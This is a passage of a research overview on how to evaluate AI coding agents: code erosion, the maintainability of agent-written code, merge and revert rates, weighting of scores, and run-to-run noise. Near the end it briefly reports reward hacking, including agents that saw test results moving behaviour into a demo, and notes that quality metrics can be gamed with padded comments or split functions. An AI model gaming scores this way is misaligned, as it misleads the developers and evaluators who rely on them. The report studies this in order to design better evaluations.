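Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts results at the next. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next checkpoint's pass rate, practically zero, and 0.167 with its cost. Changing the complexity cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor of both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502). Erosion describes how an agent organises its code, but on this evidence it's a poor predictor of whether the next change will work.

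Prompting for better code gives similar evidence. The researchers used an "anti-slop" prompt to tell agents to avoid habits such as oversized functions and needless checks. This cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But its strict solves fell from 29 checkpoints to 18, when they should have risen if eroded code were what made later checkpoints fail. GPT 5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 with no drop in its strict rate, though its isolated and core rates fell by about three points. The size of these changes is uncertain because each prompt was run only once and, under the strict rule, one early bug can spoil the results for a whole problem.

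A second prompt, which required a plan before any code, had similar but weaker effects on quality. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The code started out cleaner with these prompts, but in most cases it then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them. GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

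### The comparison with human projects

To find out what is normal, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub, from small hobby programs to widely used frameworks. The projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' checkpoints averaged about twice as much, at 0.68 and 0.44. A project's popularity made little difference to its scores.

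Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Transformers, a library of AI models, which scored 0.45 because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. That may well be deliberate, since it lets programmers change one model without affecting the others. Whether a high score is a fault therefore depends on the reason for it.

The researchers also sampled up to 30 changes from each project's history. Erosion rose over time in 53% of human projects and 77% of agent runs, while verbosity rose in 68% and 75.5%. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agent runs. But an agent's step adds a major feature to a small, new program, while two sampled changes in a human project could be one edit apart or several years apart. In a large project, one edit hardly affects the average. A fairer comparison would have people write the same 36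 programs from scratch, under the same rules.

### The same task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared how well agents could build on human-written and agent-written code. Their method, CodeThread, turns a benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers take the project as it stood before the benchmark issue and delete the contents of the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs.
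2. An agent writes the missing code. Its version must pass the project's existing tests but still fail the tests for the benchmark issue, so that the issue remains to be solved.
3. An agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once with the original human functions and once with the agent's.

Both attempts use the same issue, model and tests, so, apart from chance, the difference in success rates measures the effect of the inherited code. Patel and colleagues tested four models on tasks from four benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when it built on agent-written code, counting only tasks that all four models could attempt.

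| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop, 13.1 points for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, is also one of the better supported, because the model went from solving 117 of 259 tasks to solving 83. The FeatBench row is much weaker evidence because it covers only 16 tasks. Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. Averaged over the models, success dropped by 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 4.1 points for fixing bugs.

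The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases across all models and benchmarks. In 64.3% of these, the agent succeeded only with the human code, and in the other 35.7% only with the agent's code. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the split should be about even. The actual split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance, although the same tasks recur across the four models, so the cases aren't fully independent. Single examples can mislead, since the agent's code appeared to be the better foundation in more than 160 cases.

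The researchers dropped a task if the agent's replacement functions happened to resolve the next issue already. They had to do this to keep the two steps separate, but it may exaggerate the gap because it removes cases where the agent's code had made the next change unnecessary.

### What static measures missed

Patel and colleagues looked for features of the code that would predict which version the agent could build on. They compared cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, length, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and values in a program. None of these measures of the inherited functions predicted this.

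When the agent's functions handled bad input or errors differently from the human ones, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. Suppose the cloth shop's original code reports an error when a customer leaves the length blank, but an agent's replacement treats the blank as zero. If no test covers blank orders, both versions pass. When the shop later asks for a message telling customers to fill in the length, new code that relies on the error to trigger the message won't work with the agent's version.

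The human version also had the advantage more often when the agent wrote a larger second patch on its own code than on the human code, and when the task was easier. But all the features together explained little of the variation. A language model judge linked about a fifth of the failures it examined to the changes in error handling, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the rest.

The blank order also shows why the gap is hard to interpret. The agent's replacement behaves differently from the original, though it isn't untidy, and the existing tests don't detect the difference. Some of what CodeThread measures may therefore be incorrect code that the first set of tests failed to catch, which would be a result of weak tests more than of poor structure.

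### Inherited failures

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tried to separate these two costs. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts in total.

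Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). At the first change, where both attempts began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the later losses are probably not due to chance.

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier change. Those pairs account for most of the loss, and in them the agent's success rate on new tasks was 7.6 points lower. In one project, an agent had to make a function accept text, but it split the text into lines and lost the line-ending characters. On the next task, it copied the approach from its own faulty code and failed for the same reason. When it started from the developers' version instead, it copied the correct method and succeeded.

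When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. Agents starting from their own code did 2.7 points better when success also required the earlier tests to keep passing, and 1.1 points worse when only the new task counted. These figures exclude tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, and neither difference was statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that the problems agents leave behind are mainly failing tests, not code that is hard to work with.

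That differs from CodeThread, where the agents' functions had to pass the existing tests and still caused losses, but the two results may be compatible. The margin of error on the 1.1-point loss allows a loss of up to 3.8 points, close to CodeThread's average for bug fixes. CodeThread's second task also always concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten, while more than a quarter of the later tasks in the other study had nothing to do with the earlier changes. The other study's projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and poor structure probably matters less in a program that an agent can read in full.

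Both results support running every old test after every change. The agents in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't do this because the tests were hidden, and they almost never repaired faults they had inherited. Only 1.9% of attempts that began with failing tests ended with all tests passing. Agents should do better on projects where they can run the tests.

### Merges and reverts in real projects

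In real projects, someone usually reviews a change before the next one begins, but no maintainer did so in these experiments. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests on GitHub from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 opened by agents and 4,027 by people. Kraishan checked the merged ones for signs of trouble over the next 90 days, including reverts (changes that undo an earlier one).

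| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 76.4% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from people's, one higher and one lower, so an average for all "AI-written code" would hide the differences. The merge rate wouldn't have been a safe substitute for the revert rate, because projects merged a much smaller share of Copilot's pull requests than of people's but reverted the merged ones about as often as people's.

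Two studies of the same agents' pull requests help explain the merge rates. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. Projects merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 42% of Copilot's, so the kind of task doesn't explain Codex's lead. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 228 had closed without meaningful human attention, another 142 duplicated other work, 99 failed automatic checks, and reviewers judged just 34 incorrect or incomplete.

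The reasons for rejection also varied between agents. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, 50 of the 91 rejected Codex fixes had failed tests, while 27 of the 50 from Devin had closed after inactivity. A low merge rate can therefore mean that an agent writes faulty code, or that nobody followed up on its work.

Kraishan's revert counts are approximate. The study checked only the file that each pull request changed most, and looked for later commit messages that suggested a revert. This misses code that a maintainer rewrote without such a message, and could count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file. The human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents also worked, but the agents' pull requests also came from many other projects. Codex's low revert rate may therefore partly reflect which projects people used it on.

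### Churn and how long code survives

Churn is the amount of later change to recently written code. Kraishan measured it as the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but this tenfold difference comes almost entirely from dividing by pull request size. The median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people, so multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. Longer programs can have fewer static analysis warnings per line for the same reason.

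*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied Kraishan's churn measure to its own data from 215 projects. After accounting for differences between projects, it found no detectable difference in churn between any agent and people. It also tracked how long each of 854,139 lines stayed unchanged, and repeated the analysis with 88 combinations of reasonable choices, such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests.

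Copilot's lines lasted longer than human lines in the same projects. The result for Devin depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent. Only three found this after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so including or excluding it could change the result. Within projects, the data were too sparse to reveal a difference smaller than about threefold.

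Even a reliable figure for survival would be hard to interpret, because people change code to add features as well as to repair it. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about one in four changes to both agent and human code fixed a defect. Code can also survive because nobody uses it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that programmers modified AI-generated files less often than human ones, but couldn't rule out that the files were rarely used or hard to understand.

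### Why the field results are milder

Agents' code looks worse in SlopCodeBench and CodeThread than in these studies of real projects, partly because the code being studied is different. Reverts and churn can be measured only after a pull request is merged, and by then maintainers have rejected much of the agents' worst work and may have corrected some of the rest. People also chose which tasks to give agents. If they kept the difficult design work for themselves, the agents' code would need fewer repairs even if the agents were worse programmers.

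The outcomes also differ, because CodeThread measures whether the next change succeeds and a revert count measures whether somebody undid the last one. If patch A's three copies make a ten-minute job take half an hour, the project's history will show one ordinary commit. If the request for the shop's new minimum order came a year later, it would also fall outside the 90-day window.

All the agents in Kraishan's study date from 2025 or earlier. Codex accounts for 21,799 of the pull requests and Claude Code for only 459, so the overall agent figures mostly describe one early version of Codex. Newer agents may write better code, but people may also trust them with larger and riskier changes, so reverts could rise or fall.

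### People who extend AI-assisted code

People made 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code in the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied. An experiment in which agents do all the maintenance may therefore not measure effort that matters to human programmers, such as the time they need to understand unfamiliar code.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied how easily developers could extend code that others had written with or without AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received a randomly chosen working solution and had to extend it without AI. The researchers measured how long these new participants took, how much of the code their tests covered, how productive they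 felt, and the quality of the result on CodeHealth, a static measure that penalises signs of poor structure.

The people who extended AI-assisted code took about as long as those who extended ordinary code, and the quality of their work was similar, with no significant difference in either. The researchers concluded that any benefit from the earlier use of AI was small and very uncertain. The AI users in the first phase had finished their own task faster, with a median time saving of 30.7%, and in this experiment their use of AI didn't detectably make the code harder to extend.

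Random assignment in the second phase prevented the better programmers from choosing the better code. But participants in the first phase had mostly worked in the way they preferred, so AI users may have differed from the others in skill. The researchers adjusted for Java experience, but that can account for only part of any difference in skill. Many participants also took breaks, and their recorded working times were often estimates. Errors in those estimates could hide a modest difference in how hard the code was to change.

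The experiment also took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. A developer who works that way reads and edits the code as it appears, whereas someone who delegates a whole task to an agent may never read the code closely. The result doesn't show whether people find agents' code harder to extend. Patel and colleagues considered adding human programmers to the second step of CodeThread, which would have tested this directly, but decided recruiting enough of them wasn't feasible.

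## Choosing which score counts and combining the rest

Suppose the cloth shop is choosing between two agents. One passes more tests, but the maintainer would merge more of the other's patches. Both results may be accurate, so measuring again wouldn't settle the choice. The shop has to decide which score matters most for its purpose. The four main candidates are functional correctness, code quality, the maintainer's decision, and what the code costs later.

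### The case for correctness

Tests are the easiest of the four to use. METR noted in its August 2025 study that they run quickly and that evaluators can reuse them on every new model without a human reviewer. Code also has to be correct before anyone can use it. Patch C, for example, is tidy but would still let the shop sell −1 metres of linen.

Correctness also matters for maintenance. Pan and colleagues measured how often agents completed a later task with all the tests from earlier tasks still passing. Agents did so 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own. The entire 14-point gap came from cases where the agent's own code already failed earlier tests. Part of the gap is automatic, because an inherited failure counts against each later task until somebody repairs it. Still, even someone who cares only about future maintenance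 has good reason to check the tests first.

A precondition can't rank the candidates that meet it. Consistent test results also don't show that the tests are right, because a suite with no test for −0.5 will wrongly accept patch B on every run.

### The case for quality

Lu and colleagues argue that "correctness is now table stakes", the minimum a model needs to be worth considering, and that the question now is whether models write good code. If two agents each solve 97 of 100 tasks, a buyer will learn more from the quality of their solutions than from their failures.

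But leading models write working code reliably only for some kinds of tasks. The best agent on Real-SWE succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Cognition still measures functional correctness in FrontierCode 2.0.

Agents can also break code while trying to improve its quality. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-NFI*, asked agents to improve existing Python code without changing what it does. With the best of eight configurations, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 70.0% of valid outputs passed the checks on the code's original function.

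An evaluator who puts code quality first must also choose a tool and a counting method to measure it, because Pylint and SonarQube can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The case for the maintainer's decision

A maintainer's decision avoids some of these problems because it covers function, quality and the project's needs at once. The maintainer also has to work with the resulting code, so if they don't mind patch A's three copies of the check, an outsider has little reason to reject the patch.

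However, maintainers are expensive and inconsistent. In METR's March 2026 study, they accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. They can also miss faults that a test would find, such as the security vulnerability that Cognition's audit found in released code. Their standards can change too. METR expects that open-source projects may review code differently as agents write and review more of it. If they do, a higher merge rate in 2028 might reflect more lenient maintainers instead of better agents.

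The maintainer's decision is therefore the right measure of whether a project will accept a patch, but a less reliable measure of the code itself, especially when each patch has only one reviewer.

### The case for later cost

People mostly care about code quality because they expect bad code to slow them down. If they could observe the slowdown directly, they wouldn't need to estimate it from warnings or a reviewer's opinion. But it takes months or years to appear, and by then newer models have replaced the one under study. The slowdown also depends on which changes the project needs.

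Some of the cost is measurable straight away. The cost of an accepted patch includes the review of every rejected one:

$$\text{cost per accepted patch} = \frac{\text{agent's cost per attempt} + \text{review cost per attempt}}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

Suppose agent X costs $2 per attempt and the maintainer accepts half its patches, while agent Y costs $10 per attempt and the maintainer accepts three-quarters. Excluding review, X is cheaper, at $4 per accepted patch against $13.33. If each review takes $20 of the maintainer's time, X costs $44 per accepted patch and Y costs $40. If each accepted patch from Y also causes an extra $10 of maintenance, Y's cost rises to $50, making it more expensive than X again.

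Published costs usually cover only the agent. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports the cost of each task at the model providers' prices, and states that this excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision. The cost of later work on the code is probably most useful as a check on the quicker measures. If a static analysis rule doesn't predict extra work in a team's own projects, the team can stop using it.

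### Does tidiness matter if agents maintain the code?

METR raised the possibility that human standards for documentation, formatting and code quality matter less when AI does the work, but thought this "somewhat unlikely" because such standards seem useful to anyone as a project grows. They might matter less because AI systems have memorized more than programmers, type faster, cost less and have better short-term memory, so they may cope with code that people would find tiresome.

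Some results from Pan and colleagues support the idea. They looked at cases where an agent's earlier code passed all the old tests, and measured six properties of that code, including its size, its complexity and how much other code depended on it. None of the six clearly predicted when the agent would fail a task it could solve when starting from the developers' code. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they typically used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code than from the developers'.

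Other results suggest that design still matters to agents. Patel and colleagues found that agents solved fewer follow-on tasks when they built on agent-written functions, even though those functions passed the existing tests. Pan and colleagues also found that earlier agent changes to the functions that the next task needed to modify were associated with 14% fewer tokens and with more cases where only the agent's version led to success. Simpler code was also associated with more of those successes. These associations are tentative because the researchers examined 24 and only four were clear, about one of which could easily be due to chance.

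The projects in that study were also small, and people still make most of the later changes to agents' code in the real projects that Rahman and colleagues followed. A team whose code only agents will read could reasonably drop rules about comment style, but it shouldn't assume it can also ignore how the program handles errors or where each piece of logic belongs.

### Reporting the scores separately

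The simplest way to handle several measures is to publish all of them and let readers decide how much each one matters. But separate scores may not produce a ranking, and someone who has to choose one agent may look only at whichever number comes first.

Others may also drop some scores when they republish results. Cognition publishes both a pass rate and a quality-weighted score for FrontierCode, but Epoch AI's page on version 1.1 shows only the weighted score, so its readers can't tell whether a low-scoring model wrote code that failed essential requirements or acceptable code with many small faults.

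### A correctness gate, and what happens to the failures

A second method is to require correct code first and then measure quality. FrontierCode does this by giving a score of zero to any patch that fails a blocking criterion. SWE-NFI shows that the results depend heavily on whether failed solutions count as zero or are excluded from the average.

The benchmark has 188 tasks based on merged pull requests from 48 Python projects. Each asks for an improvement to documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style or program logic. Xue and colleagues wrote 92 rules that a program can check, such as a ban on certain outdated library functions. The quality score is the change in the percentage of rules the code satisfies. For example, if code goes from satisfying 11 of the 22 library rules to 12, its library score is 4.5 points.

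Each configuration attempted every task five times. An output had to be valid Python and then pass checks that it still did its original job. Xue and colleagues averaged the quality scores only over outputs that passed, so those scores are conditional on passing. The last column below instead counts every failed attempt as zero. It is approximate because it comes from multiplying the published averages.

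| Source of the code | Valid outputs | Valid outputs that kept their function | Library score, passing outputs only | Library score, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek | 83.8% | 11.5% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Codex | 99.3% | 64.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Code | 93.7% | 70.0% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Human developers | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek has the highest library score of all eight configurations, nearly double that of the human developers, but the score is based on only about 90 of its 940 attempts. When failures count as zero, it ranks last in the table and the human developers rank first instead of last.

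A conditional score leaves out the tasks a configuration failed, so it can favour one that rarely succeeds. The few tasks left may be the easiest, or may happen to contain more outdated library calls to replace. The configuration's lead over Codex is also only half a point, or about one extra rule satisfied in every nine outputs.

Counting failures as zero treats a broken patch the same as no patch, even though somebody has to find the fault, and the project is worse off if nobody does. The gate can also hide the reason for a failure. When DeepSeek ran in a different harness, Aider, it kept the code's function in 67.0% of its valid outputs, so the 11.5% can't be due to the model alone.

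### A weighted average

Averaging two measures gives a single ranking, but that ranking may depend on the weights. Two models tested on SlopCodeBench, the benchmark in which agents extend their own programs, illustrate this. The isolated solve rate, which ignores tests from earlier stages, can serve as the correctness score. Erosion runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better, so 100 × (1 − erosion) gives a quality score out of 100.

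| Model | Isolated solve rate | 100 × (1 − erosion) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 13.8 | 34 |

If correctness has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, Opus leads when

$$20.9w + 25(1-w) > 13.8w + 34(1-w)$$

This simplifies to 7.1w > 9(1 − w), so w must be greater than 9/16.1, or about 0.56. With equal weights, GPT 5.4 Mini leads 23.9 to 22.95. It still ranks first if correctness gets 55% of the weight, but Opus ranks first at 57%.

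The threshold also moves with the choice of measures. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates and two quality measures, and other combinations of these give very different answers:

| Correctness measure | Quality measure | Opus leads if correctness has a weight above |
|---|---|---|
| Strict solve rate | Erosion | 0.66 |
| Isolated solve rate | Erosion | 0.56 |
| Core solve rate | Erosion | 0.39 |
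| Isolated solve rate | Verbosity | 0.22 |

None of these thresholds is the right one, because there is no natural way to decide how many percentage points of erosion one percentage point of solve rate is worth. Weights are easier to defend when they convert both measures into the same unit, such as hours of a programmer's time.

An average also lets a high quality score make up for code that doesn't work. A program made of short functions that do nothing would have no erosion and solve no tasks. With equal weights, it would score 50, higher than the best real model, GPT 5.5, which scores 39.6. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring code to pass a correctness check before averaging its scores.

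Averages of several benchmarks have a similar problem with hidden weights. Artificial Analysis gives each of the three benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index a third of the weight, but equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If models' scores differ by 40 points on one benchmark and by 10 on another, the first will largely determine the ranking. Artificial Analysis advises readers to look at the individual results as well, because agents with similar index scores can have different strengths.

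### Keeping every model that no other beats

The fourth method needs no weights. The evaluator removes a model only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier.

On SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 has both the highest isolated solve rate (28.1%) and the lowest erosion (0.49) of the 15 models, so it ranks first however the two scores are weighted. A buyer who can use GPT 5.5 doesn't need to decide how Opus 4.6 compares with GPT 5.4 Mini.

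Adding cost as a third measure leaves seven models. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Mini remain because they cost $0.72 and $0.45 per checkpoint, less than GPT 5.5 at $1.51. Opus 4.6 drops out because it cost $3.17 and GPT 5.5 did better on all three measures. The method is good at removing bad options, but it may leave many others and gives no way to choose between them. Cognition's October results show the same pattern. On its plot of FrontierCode 2.0 scores against cost, the frontier has Claude Opus 5.5 at the expensive end and three smaller models (Luna, Haiku and Sol) at the cheap end.

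A tiny difference in score can put a model on the frontier. If the core solve rate replaces the isolated rate, Opus 4.6 returns to the frontier because it scored 67.3% and GPT 5.5 scored 66.8%, a difference of one checkpoint out of 196. The evaluator should treat two scores as equal unless the gap is larger than chance would explain.

### Telling a real reversal from noise

One model may lead on correctness and another on quality. If the two write code of equal quality, chance alone will put the less correct one ahead on quality about half the time. To show that the models' ranking reverses between the two measures, the evaluator needs evidence that neither lead is due to chance.

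Both models should attempt the same tasks, so that the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose that on 200 tasks, model A solves 120 and model B solves 108, a lead of six percentage points. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't affect that lead. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c, the standard error of the difference over n tasks is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

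If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 18, the standard error of A's six-point lead is 3.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 12.7 points, so B might be just as good. If A alone solved 20 and B alone solved 8, the lead is still six points, but the interval is 0.9 to 11.1, which excludes zero. Each model's overall score is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from the scores alone whether the lead is real.

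For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences, and the correlations between the models' results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that a separate error bar for each model isn't enough in general, because the uncertainty in a comparison depends on which two models are compared.

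Tasks from the same project also tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 tasks provide less information than 200 independent ones would. Pan and colleagues therefore resampled whole projects when calculating their intervals. Their 14.0-point gap is far larger than the 1.8-point difference between attempts that began from identical code. The gap came from 346 tasks that agents completed only when starting from the developers' code and 66 that they completed only when starting from their own.

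Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck on a score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models in two harnesses. The success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero didn't remove the variation. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculated that detecting a two-point improvement would take about nine runs, and detecting a one-point improvement would take about 36, four times as many.

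Many published leads are smaller than the variation between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, but each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks. Its advantage on one of those tasks was 0.300, and nobody had repeated the runs to check that result.

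The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between the models on each measure. A genuine reversal requires both intervals to exclude zero, in opposite directions. If only the correctness interval excludes zero, the evidence shows that one model is more correct, but not which one writes better code. In METR's March study, for example, maintainers preferred Claude Opus 4's code to GPT-5's, but this didn't reverse an established ranking because the two models had performed nearly equally on tests.

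An unreliable measure can also make two qualities look less related than they are. Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose correctness and quality have a true correlation of 0.8, the tests have a reliability of 0.9 and a single reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be only 0.48. Having several maintainers rate each patch would bring the observed correlation closer to 0.8.

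An evaluator who searches a large table for reversals will find some by chance. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and about five of those would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good. A reversal that the evaluator did not predict before seeing the results needs confirmation on new tasks.

### Matching the score to the decision

For a disposable script, such as one that renames last year's fabric photos, correctness on the actual files is almost all that matters. The user can check the result and delete the script. Its style matters only if people keep using it, which often happens. Testing on a copy first is worthwhile for a script that deletes files, even if it will only run once.

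A patch to a maintained library should pass the new tests and all the old ones, and then the maintainer should decide whether to merge it. A team comparing agents for this work should use a joint score that counts a patch as a success only if it passes those tests and the maintainer accepts it. Static analysis can help reviewers find particular faults, but the evidence that its total warning counts predict later problems is too weak to justify overriding a maintainer's decision.

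Security-sensitive code should have to pass security tests as well as functional tests. Averaging the scores would be dangerous, because tidy, fast code could score well even if its password check reveals which usernames exist. In SusVibes, most of the solutions that worked failed the security tests. Passing a security suite rules out only the attacks it contains, so a specialist should still review the code.

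Someone buying access to a model can use published benchmarks to draw up a shortlist of models that no other model beats on both performance and price. The final choice should depend on a trial with the buyer's own tasks, harness and reviewers, judged by the cost per accepted patch. On SWE-NFI, Claude Code used about 425,000 tokens per successful improvement, roughly 100 times as many as Codex (about 4,300), although the two preserved the code's function at similar rates. Total cost alone can mislead, because Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 had the lowest total cost but produced no successful improvements.

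To predict AI's effect on software work, forecasters need measures close to that work, repeated over time under the same rules. METR advises them to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, at a time when leading models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. Even in a careful study, the trend can depend on the method. In METR's raw figures, the gap between test scores and merge rates grew by a statistically significant 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6). Adjusting for rejected human patches reduces the growth to 9.6 points a year, which is not statistically significant.

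The choice of score matters most in training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. METR warned in August 2025 that optimising models against automatic scores could increase reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended work, and might not make programmers more productive. In the table-component experiment, agents that could see test results moved behaviour into the demo, which is a similar problem that appeared without any training.

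Rewarding a quality score would create other shortcuts. A model could raise Radon's maintainability index by adding comments, or lower erosion by splitting a complicated function into pieces that are no easier to follow. A correctness gate would stop it from earning the reward with empty programs, but a model that never passes the gate gets no signal about how to improve, so developers may need to give partial credit early on. They should also keep at least one measure out of training. If the rewarded score rises but maintainers' opinions of the code don't improve, the model has probably learned to raise the score without writing better code.

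### What an evaluator should publish

Readers with different purposes can use the same evaluation if the evaluator publishes enough of it. At a minimum, the report should give:

- the versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, the limits on time and money, and whether the agent could see the tests or use the internet
- the number of tasks, the projects they came from and any that the evaluator excluded
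- the exact rule for success, with rates of false passes and false fails from a hand-checked sample of patches
- the success rate over all attempts, including crashes, refusals and runs that reached a limit
- the quality measure, both among working solutions and as a joint score over all tasks
- the number of runs per task, and an interval for each difference between models
- the cost per successful task, including people's time if the evaluator measured it
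- the result for each task, so that readers can apply their own weights and compare models on the tasks they both solved

For the cloth shop, the main finding might then read: "Agent X passed every test in 62% of attempts and agent Y in 57%, a difference of 5 points (95% interval −1 to 11). The maintainers would have merged 31% of X's attempts and 40% of Y's, a difference of 9 points in Y's favour (2 to 16)." The shop could conclude that Y is the better choice for code it plans to keep, and that the two agents may be equally good at writing code that works.
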